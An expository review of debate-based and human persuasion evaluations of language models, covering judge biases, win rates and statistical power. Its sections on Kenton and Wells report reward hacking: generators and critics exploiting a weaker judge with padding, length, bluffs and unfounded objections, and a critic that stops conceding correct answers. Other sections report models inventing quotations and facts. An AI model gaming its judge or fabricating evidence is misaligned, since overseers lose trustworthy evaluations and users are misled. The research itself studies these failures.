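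Even the debater had not necessarily become better at rebuttal. Judges were right in 77% of debates, averaged over all checkpoints, and 75% of the time when they instead read speeches by two consultants, one for each answer, who had never seen each other's arguments. Judges were also as accurate in debates with only one speech per side, which gave neither side a chance to reply, as in full debates. The later checkpoints seem to have won by presenting more evidence, so a rating from such a tournament would be a poor measure of how well a model answers an opponent.

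### When both sides keep learning

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested whether debate prevents reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks by exploiting the judge's errors and neglects the task.

The model played two roles. As the generator, it solved a mathematics problem and could give any answer. As the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained the generator with the same judge but no critic. They used the official answers only to measure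 accuracy, never in training.

Without a critic, the generator's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It increasingly added text meant to sway the judge, and one such tactic appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
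|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Official answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the official answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Someone training a model on tasks without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training then.

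The researchers had to compare checkpoints to see when each role was improving, because the win rate between two sides that are both learning may not show their progress. Suppose a generator convinces the judge in 60% of its debates with the current critic, and the figure is still 60% much later. Neither side may have improved, or both may have improved at the same pace.

Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each generator against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Later generators won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics won more often against the same generator for roughly the first quarter. Neither role showed consistent gains beyond those points. They also found no clear sign of cycles, in which a new strategy beats the latest opponent but loses to an earlier one.

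The same reasoning applies to public releases. Having a new release debate itself can't show that it is better than the old one, no matter how the quality of the debates has changed. The new release has to debate the old one, which serves as a fixed opponent.

The generator's later checkpoints appear to be better at the task. Its accuracy on unseen problems levelled off at about the same point as its gains against fixed critics, which suggests that it won more often because it solved more problems.

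In early experiments without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A tournament between those checkpoints would have appeared to show dramatic progress. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default lead players to exploit the judge to some extent, unless the designers restrict them. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which restored the balance but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors.

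Under these limits, the critic often found steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify. It also raised trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problems, though these seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began to bluff, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the stronger judge.

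In a separate test, the researchers used the official answers to reward a critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. Recognizing that a solution is wrong and convincing a judge of that are evidently different skills, and a debate rating measures only the ability to convince.

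### A similar experiment with a worse outcome

In 2026, Wells and colleagues also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with unfounded objections, and this grew worse as training went on. Later versions of the critic were therefore better at getting correct solutions rejected.

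Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment, a version of Qwen3, could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. The easy problems may also help explain the critic's behaviour, because a critic rewarded only when the judge rejects a solution can rarely win honestly if most solutions are correct. But the two experiments also used different models, judges and training methods, so we can't isolate the cause by comparing them. Carro and colleagues review both experiments and the one by Arnesen and colleagues, and they consider how to prevent exploitation of the judge an open problem.

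Training to win can also make a model unwilling to concede. Early in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic frequently admitted that a solution was correct. Late in training it rarely did, because the reward for winning had overridden even explicit instructions to confirm correct solutions and treat the truth as its primary duty. If a developer's training has a similar effect on a publicly released model, that model could climb in a debate ranking simply because it has stopped admitting when its opponent is right.

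## Experiments with human audiences

In most of the debates described so far, a language model picked the winner. Researchers who test persuasiveness on people either ask the audience which side won, or ask for each listener's opinion before and after the debate and measure how much it changed.

### Verdicts and changes of opinion

A verdict is simple to collect and compares two speakers directly, so organisers can turn human verdicts into ratings just as they do with a model's. To measure a change of opinion, researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then read an argument or talk to the persuader, and answer again. People's answers also drift for other reasons, such as inattention or a wish to please the researchers, so a control group does something unrelated between the two questions. The effect of the persuasion is

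average change among those who met the persuader − average change in the control group.

The researchers compare two releases by subtracting one's effect from the other's. They measure both effects against the same control group, so the control group's figure cancels out and can't change which release is more persuasive. They still need the control group to tell whether either release persuaded anyone.

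The two measurements can give different results. Suppose 30 of 100 listeners support a motion before a debate and 45 support it afterwards. The proposing side gained 15 listeners, but most of the audience still disagrees with it and may name the other side the winner for that reason. A listener can also admire a speech without changing their mind. When two equally persuasive speakers debate, the average opinion may not move, even though either speaker alone would have moved it.

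The audience's starting opinions also affect the result, because a side that nearly everyone already supports has few people left to persuade. Debate experiments with human judges therefore still need each system to argue both sides. In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025), people scored competing AI systems' speeches for persuasiveness and recorded their own opinions before and after. In one comparison, two systems debated each of seven motions twice, swapping sides. The side against the motion won both debates on three motions and the side in favour won both on one, so those four motions gave no indication of which system was better.

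Verdicts and changes of opinion often agree. Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether a model or a person had argued it. It is hard to tell which came first, because listeners may credit the speaker who changed their minds, or they may pick a winner and then adjust their opinion to match. An organiser could avoid this problem by asking half of the audience for a verdict and the other half for their opinions.

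### Three generations of Claude

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues compared three generations of Claude models. They chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side. Each model wrote arguments of about 250 words for these 56 claims. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and then rated their support again.

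Within each size class, newer models moved opinions further. Among the small models, Claude 3 Haiku did better than Claude Instant 1.2. Among the large ones, Claude 3 Opus did better than Claude 2, which did better than Claude 1.3. If the models within each class had been equally persuasive, both classes would have ranked in order of release by chance one time in twelve. Human-written arguments moved opinions furthest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant.

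Most readers kept the same rating or raised it by one point. With four prompts for each claim and three readers for each argument, each model's score is based on about 672 readings. If readers' changes have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 0.11 points, so the study could have missed a small difference between releases.

As a control, people read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their opinions barely moved, which makes careless answering an unlikely explanation for the other results. Anthropic acknowledged that some participants may have felt they ought to report a change. The control is less useful for ruling this out, because someone who would try to please the researchers on space ethics probably wouldn't do so on when water freezes. But this pressure should have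 raised every model's score by a similar amount, so it doesn't explain why newer models scored higher.

The prompts are a bigger problem for comparing releases. Of the four, the one that produced the most persuasive arguments allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Each model's score is an average over all four prompts, so a release that had become less likely to fabricate evidence could have scored lower as a result.

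### Two releases of GPT-4o

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of two versions of one model. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position it had been assigned. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The last experiment included the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how far each model in that experiment moved opinions, compared with a control group.

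| Model | Effect on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 |

In a direct comparison, the two GPT-4o releases differed by 3.50 points, a gap with less than a 0.1% probability of arising by chance. As far as outsiders can tell, the two are the same size and differ only in post-training, when a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text.

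That gap is large compared with the effect of scale. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in the earlier training stage was associated with a gain of 1.59 points, so a hundredfold increase would be expected to add only 3.19. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger than GPT-4o, were both less persuasive than GPT-4o's March release.

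Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. The most effective method, best-of-N sampling, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and used a scoring model, trained on earlier conversations, to predict which would change the listener's mind most. It added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two Llama 3.1 models, and the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, became about as persuasive as the August release of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to one another.

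The March release was also less accurate than the August release. The share of its factual claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Telling the March release to argue with facts and evidence, rather than giving it other instructions, raised the number of checkable claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

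The false claims don't seem to explain its success. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The simplest explanation is that making many claims persuades people, and that a model producing many claims gets more of them wrong.

These conversations are a form of consultancy, the format in which Carro and colleagues' participants changed their minds without moving towards the truth. In a debate, an opponent could attack the March release's false claims, which might shrink its lead over the August release. The lead could also grow if the opponent couldn't answer so many claims in the space allowed.

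Suppose that people's final answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their first answers. An experiment would then need about 510 conversations per release to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 6,300 conversations per release.

### What became of OpenAI's persuasion tests

For a time, OpenAI tested how persuasive its own releases were. Its *o1 System Card* (2024) describes four tests, two of them with human raters. One of those two used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Raters scored replies by models and by forum members from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. A model's percentile is the chance that a randomly chosen reply from the model scores higher than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o and the o1 models all scored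 in roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. The 2022 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, had reached only the 38th, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*.

That is a large improvement between generations, but the test measures how persuasive a reply seems to a rater, not whether it would have changed the mind of the person who wrote the original post. The newer models all scored at about the same level, so the test also did little to distinguish one release from the next.

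In the other human test, people read two short political messages, written by different models for the same side, and chose the more persuasive one. In December 2024, o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave o1's win rate against GPT-4o as 53.3%. These rates put o1 20 rating points behind GPT-4o in December and 23 points ahead in January.

A change in GPT-4o could explain the reversal, because OpenAI always used the latest deployed version and had already warned that an update had altered some earlier results. Chance could also explain it, unless each test had more than about 500 comparisons. Either way, a reader who saw only one of the two documents would have thought the ranking was more settled than it was.

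The December test also didn't use the public version of o1. OpenAI had trained that version to refuse political persuasion, so the testers used an earlier one without that training. A public release's low score on political topics can therefore reflect its maker's policy rather than the model's ability.

The human tests soon disappeared from OpenAI's reports. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, describes only the two tests in which a model tries to manipulate another model. OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because persuasion in the world also depends on how people personalise and distribute content and how often others see it. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It said it would handle the risk through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political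 campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new framework, lists the tracked categories as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

thezvi had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, and objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it was no longer even a subject for research under the new one. Shyam Krishna, a RAND Europe researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. The decision also makes releases harder to compare, because OpenAI's human tests had put successive models through the same procedure, which independent researchers seldom do.

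### How little a meta-analysis could detect

The evidence so far suggests that persuasiveness can differ considerably between releases. However, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant difference between groups of models. It combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that had compared models with human persuaders, and found the two equally persuasive on average.

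The researchers grouped the 12 estimates from the seven studies by model, with five for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, four for GPT-4 models and three for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could combine studies with different scales. The GPT-3 group scored 0.06 standard deviations below the GPT-4 group, with a 95% interval from 0.25 below to 0.12 above. A test across all three groups found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.596).

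An interval that wide implies a standard error of about 0.094. For the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.26 standard deviations. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is 6.6 points, nearly twice the gap between the two releases of GPT-4o. The meta-analysis would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap the size of the one between those releases.

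Even with more studies, the comparison between groups of models would be indirect, because each estimate compares a model with people, and the people differed from study to study. Some were ordinary participants and others had a financial incentive to persuade, so a group of models can look weak because its human opponents were strong.

The groups also did different tasks. All five GPT-3 estimates came from single written messages, and all three Claude estimates came from conversations. Only the GPT-4 group had both kinds. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for format and subject, the order of the two GPT groups reversed, with GPT-3 0.22 standard deviations ahead of GPT-4. That result was statistically significant, but the adjusted model fitted six parameters to 12 estimates, and the researchers warn that it may have fitted noise.

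The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence against real differences between versions. The GPT-4o comparison deserves more weight on this question because it randomly assigned people to the two releases and kept the task the same.

### Llama 3.1 against experienced debaters

Experiments with human opponents can show how well models debate compared with people, but usually not which release is better. Belluzzo and colleagues had the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 face 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion before an audience. Each debate had six turns. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

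Both numbers are less exact than they look. With five raters per debate, 51.2% corresponds to 256 of 500 votes. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points if all the votes were independent, and about 10 if raters of the same debate always agreed. The human debaters averaged only five debates each, so changing a few opponents or motions could have moved the model several places up or down the ranking.

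When scoring individual qualities, raters generally marked the model higher than people for presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. They rated the two about equally on most questions of substance, such as evidence and originality. A new release with better presentation but no better arguments might therefore win more verdicts from a human audience.

### The AI Security Institute's contest with experts

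*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study with a less balanced result. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

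The human persuaders included winners from a tournament of 1,154 online workers, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional fundraisers. The debaters chose the issues they thought they could argue best, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on a 100-point scale | AI's lead |
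|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual human persuader did better than the models' average. Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

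The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, review their old conversations and see what it would have written in their place. After eight hours of this coaching, their effect was one point higher, a change that could easily be due to chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The study tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, but its main results combine all six. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the most persuasive of them. This fits a trend towards more persuasive releases, although comparing a model with its rivals doesn't directly test one Claude release against the next.

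### Speed and quantity of information

Belluzzo and colleagues found AI and human debaters nearly equal, but the institute found a clear lead for AI. The two studies used different models and formats. In an Oxford-style debate, speakers take turns before an audience, while the institute's models could write as much as they liked to one person. Those models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The elite debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to reply.

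To find out how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made some models write messages about as long as the debaters' and take about as long to send them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

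The main advantage seems to have been the number of factual claims a model could fit into a conversation. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims and restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

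However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, to between four and five per conversation. The restricted models made more than twice as many and were no more persuasive. Each claim seems to persuade more when a person makes it, perhaps because people choose their claims better or respond more closely to the listener. Claims may also matter less when they arrive slowly.

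The length limit is an important choice in a debate evaluation. Many organisers cap speeches at 100 or 150 words, which removes much of the models' advantage in free conversation. In the 2025 experiments, the March release of GPT-4o had its largest lead over the August release when both were told to argue with information. A tight word limit might therefore hide a difference between two releases that people would notice in ordinary use.

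### Does persuasion in the laboratory carry over?

Researchers disagree about how much these results show about persuasion outside an experiment. One objection is that participants don't behave like ordinary readers or voters, because they have agreed to take part and researchers pay them to read or reply. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck, since the long conversations that change minds most may be the ones people are least likely to have by choice.

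Anthropic made a similar point about written arguments in 2024. People usually form opinions through their experiences, friends and trusted sources, which may have little in common with reading an isolated argument. The 2026 study has a related limitation because its persuaders were strangers to the listeners, and a message from a friend or a doctor may affect them quite differently.

People might also resist persuasion when they know it comes from a machine. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models swayed participants and audiences in debates, but people who knew or suspected an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In their own 2026 experiments, participants found the unrestricted models less humanlike than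 the restricted ones but were more persuaded by them.

The last of the 2026 experiments offers some evidence that the effects carry over to decisions about real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The fundraisers weren't weak opponents, since their firm had collected more than £800,000 for the same charity.

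This is better evidence than a questionnaire answer because the participants gave up money, but the sum was small and came from the researchers. Earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's effect on attitudes may not predict its effect on actions, so a release that changes more opinions won't necessarily raise more money.

The two sides also interpret the evidence on lasting effects differently. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the later study, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. When the researchers gave participants a new offer to donate, they found no remaining effect from either.

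A change in opinion that is still measurable after months is unlikely to be just politeness towards the researchers. However, a persuader whose effect shrinks by about 85% within a year has changed few minds permanently. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and repeated conversations might maintain or increase the effect, but the experiments tested only a single conversation on each issue.

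The number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive its model is. If the total change in opinion is the number of people reached multiplied by the average effect, a campaign using the August release of GPT-4o could match one using the March release by reaching 36% more people. Messages often differ in reach by far more than that. Hackenburg and colleagues give this as a reason for caution, and note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations. Cheap automated conversation could increase both reach and persuasiveness.

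One version's lead over another would be especially hard to detect after a delay. If the 3.5-point gap between the two GPT-4o releases faded as fast as the AI's effect did in the 2026 follow-up, about half a point would remain. The margin of error in that follow-up was about one point on the difference between AI and human persuaders, so a half-point gap would probably not have shown up.

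## How the judge affects the result

Human audiences are slow and expensive, so most debate evaluations use a language model as the judge. This may bias the ranking, because the judge's standard may suit one model better whichever seat that model argues from. Moniri and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair however strong or weak the judge is, since both models argue from both seats before the same judge, but swapping seats wouldn't remove this kind of bias.

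### What a side swap cancels

The table shows how often a new release would beat an old one that argues equally well, depending on the judge's preferences.

| The judge prefers | New release wins from the first seat | New release wins from the second seat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The first speaker | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| The new release's style | 60% | 60% | 60% |
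| Both the first speaker and the new style | 78% | 39% | 58% |

Having each release speak first once cancels out a judge's preference for the first speaker, but not a preference for the new release's style, which is the same in both positions. If that preference alone gives the new release a 60% win rate, the release appears to lead by 70 rating points, and running more debates would only measure this false lead more precisely.

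The bottom row comes from multiplying the odds. Speaking first gives odds of 7 to 3 and the preferred style gives 3 to 2, so the new release has odds of 3.5 to 1 when it speaks first and 0.64 to 1 when it speaks second. Its overall win rate is slightly lower than with the style preference alone. If the favoured seat won 95% of debates between equals, the same style would raise the overall win rate to only 52%. Swapping sides therefore doesn't undo all the effects of a strong seat preference, which also hides differences between the models.

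Whether a judge's preference for style is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. If the model's users share that preference, the new release is more persuasive to them, even though it doesn't reason any better.

### Position

Model judges can respond more to the order of two texts than to their content. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and asked them to pick the more persuasive reply. Only one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind.

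| Judge | Accuracy, successful reply first | Accuracy, successful reply second | Accuracy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.4% | 85.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37.6% | 78.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.4% | 84.0% | 60.4% |

Llama chose the second reply 82% of the time when it was the successful one and 69% of the time when it was not, so the content of the replies shifted its choices by only about 12 percentage points. Its accuracy was 82% when the successful reply came second and 31% when it came first. Pairs in which Llama picked the same reply in both orders add nothing to this 51-point difference, because it was either right both times or wrong both times. Order must therefore have decided at least 51% of the pairs.

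These models are fairly small or old, and they were comparing single messages. Position also affected the judges in Khan and colleagues' story debates, though to very different degrees. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias, while GPT-4-Turbo's was about as small as people's. A base version of GPT-4, without chatbot training, always chose answer A.

The researchers had each model judge read every debate twice, swapping which debater appeared first. This works when the debaters write simultaneously. When they take turns, swapping the speeches would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the organisers have to rerun the debate with the other debater going first. They then can't separate the judge's preference for a position in the transcript from any advantage of speaking last.

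To avoid the order effect, Labruna and colleagues had models score each reply separately from 1 to 10. Five models picked the reply that had changed the poster's mind 54 to 57% of the time, or 59 to 62% when they could also read the original post. The best result, 64.5%, came from a small classifier trained on OpenAI o3's scores for six persuasion strategies. Predicting what changed one person's mind is hard, so even a good judge would make many mistakes. Separate scoring suits debates poorly because a rebuttal is hard to assess without the argument it answers.

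### Length and quotations

To test for a length bias, Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo write speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words. Longer speeches got higher ratings. This bias had already made one of their own results hard to interpret. Debaters that revised their speeches after criticism won more often but also wrote much longer speeches, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved.

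Claude sometimes exceeded the requested length by 70 words, so the researchers asked for 100 words and rejected any speech outside a range of 70 to 150. GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to 100 words, while other models varied more. Even under this rule, one release could write twice as much as another, so a developer should compare word counts before crediting a new release with better arguments.

Judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations from the story, but model judges sometimes accepted unverified ones. Weaker debaters tended to use more invented quotations, so a judge that accepts them can narrow the gap between weak and strong debaters. Such a judge can also penalise a new release that has stopped inventing evidence.

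### Replacing one model judge with another

A result that depends on one judge's preferences should change under a different judge. Moniri and colleagues repeated the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's debates with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the judge. The table shows the topics Llama 2 won and lost under each judge.

| Opponent | GPT-4 as judge | Llama 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6–0 | 7–0 |
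| Llama 2 70B | 0–7 | 0–4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2–13 | 0–6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14–0 | 16–2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 8–0 | 17–0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0–5 | 8–4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0–7 | 0–4 |
| GPT-4 | 0–24 | 0–21 |

The winner changed only against Mixtral, where the score went from 0–5 to 8–4. Such a shift would happen by chance about 3% of the time for any one opponent, so it is not surprising as the most extreme of eight results.

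The size of the leads varied more between judges. Counting draws as half a win, Llama 3 was 164 rating points ahead of Llama 2 13B when GPT-4 judged and 85 points ahead when Llama 3 judged its own debates. With 25 topics, luck could explain much of that difference, but a developer measuring Llama 3's progress would have got very different estimates from the two judges.

Cao and Zhao ran a separate tournament for each of seven judges, using the same four debaters. Each debater took part in 300 debates per tournament.

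| Judge | Mistral Large wins | GPT-4o mini wins | Mixtral 8x7B wins | Mistral 7B wins | Mistral Large's lead over GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 209 | 176 | 122 | 93 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 191 | 126 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 | 41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 202 | 190 | 127 | 81 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the exam | 169 | 167 | 147 | 117 | 2 |
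| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 | −1 |

Six of the seven judges produced the same ranking, and the seventh, Mistral 7B, failed to tell the debaters apart. Cao and Zhao conclude that the ranking is robust as long as the judge can follow instructions, and that weak judges can reliably evaluate stronger debaters.

That conclusion is convincing for models as far apart as Mistral Large and Mistral 7B, but much less so for close ones. Mistral Large finished 41 wins ahead of GPT-4o mini in one tournament and only two ahead in another. The two Llama judges gave it leads of only two and five wins, which could easily be luck.

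Weak judges also make every gap look smaller. Suppose a judge decides at random in a share u of debates and otherwise picks the better debater with probability p. The better debater then wins

u/2 + (1 − u)p

of the time. If half of the verdicts are random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%, and the number of matchups needed to detect the difference rises from about 200 to 780. Khan and colleagues observed the same pattern, with stronger judges spreading the debaters' ratings further apart.

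Using a different judge also changed the final ranks of some of the 20 debaters and reversed the small, uncertain gap between Claude 1.3 and 2.1.

Judges disagree more about individual debates than about rankings. In Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark, agreement between judges is 0.58 when a tie counts as a separate verdict and 0.85 on clear wins. The correlation between the margins they award is only 0.43, so one judge's margin accounts for about 18% of the variation in another's (0.43²). An organiser who averages margins is therefore relying on a much less dependable part of the verdict than the choice of winner.

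### Replacing the model with people

Moniri and colleagues also asked three student volunteers to judge the 50 debates between the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The students agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 of them, or 81.3% on average.

Part of that agreement may be unrelated to which model argued better. GPT-4's verdicts left 18 of the 25 topics without a winner, usually because the same seat won both debates. A student who agreed with GPT-4 on all 36 debates on those topics and disagreed on the other 14 would still match its verdicts 72% of the time.

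The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the disagreements favour one model. If GPT-4 and the students disagree on 19% of debates, those disagreements could be split evenly between the two models, or GPT-4 could have chosen the larger Llama every time. In the second case, GPT-4's verdicts would give that model a win rate 19 percentage points higher than the students' verdicts would. Anyone checking a judge against people should therefore report each model's win rate under the judge and under the people.

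*Debatable Intelligence*, by Sternlicht and colleagues, made a broader comparison, with 23 models. The larger ones resembled people in some of their individual ratings but not in their overall judging behaviour. Both can be true because a judge can rank speeches in roughly the same order as a person while giving far more of them high marks. This difference would cancel out in a head-to-head contest, but not if a developer had a model mark the new release and compared the results with marks people gave the old one. The test covers single speeches, so it doesn't show how well models follow an exchange of rebuttals.

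### Judges from the same family

Same-family preference, a judge's tendency to favour models from its own maker, is hard to measure because the favoured model may have argued better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore treats the judge's maker as an experimental factor, and notes earlier findings that raw score differences can mix bias with real differences in quality.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple correction. For text from family G,

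preference = win rate according to G's own judge − average win rate according to the other judges.

All the judges read the same text, so the text's quality should affect both terms equally. The preferences in that study were small, and a Qwen judge favoured Qwen models 2.78 percentage points less than the other judges did.

Other measurements vary widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *UDA* (2025) compares how judges rated their own answers with how other judges rated them, and finds differences from −38% to +90% on one set of questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts both human ratings and the average rating from judges outside the family. After that correction, none of three families showed a detectable preference, and the largest deviation was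 0.035 standard deviations, toward harsher scores.

The studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different model families. Llama judges showed no family preference in either study that measured it, and Qwen judges were, if anything, slightly biased against their own family. Most of the evidence of favouritism concerns Claude and GPT, which are among the models developers most often use as judges.

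These studies all concern written answers, but the seven tournaments by Cao and Zhao allow a rough check for debates. GPT-4o mini, the only debater not made by Mistral, won 63.8% of its debates under the two OpenAI judges and 61.0% under the two Mistral judges that could tell the debaters apart. The 2.8-point difference has a standard error of about the same size, so it isn't evidence that judges prefer debaters from their own company. Khan and colleagues also found no clear sign that judges gave higher rankings to debaters built from the judge's own model.

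### When both debaters are the judge's relatives

When two releases of one model debate each other, a judge from the same family may favour both equally. Suppose a Claude judge raises any Claude model's win rate against other developers' models by eight percentage points. In a debate between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, this preference would cancel out. In a general tournament, both models' ratings would be too high, but the gap between them would be about right.

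A judge's preference for text like its own doesn't cancel out if one release is more similar to the judge than the other. The clearest case is a release that judges its own debates against its predecessor. If this preference wins it 55% of debates against an equally good predecessor, it will appear 35 points better, twice the gap between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In a test with 780 matchups, that false gap would usually be statistically significant.

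A developer could have both releases judge and average their verdicts, but this cancels the bias only if each favours itself to the same degree. In *Play Favorites*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers, while its predecessor, Claude 3 Sonnet, showed almost no such bias. Averaging the two judges would have halved the newer model's advantage without removing it. The bias was also about as large as the 0.02 gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change the order of closely matched models.

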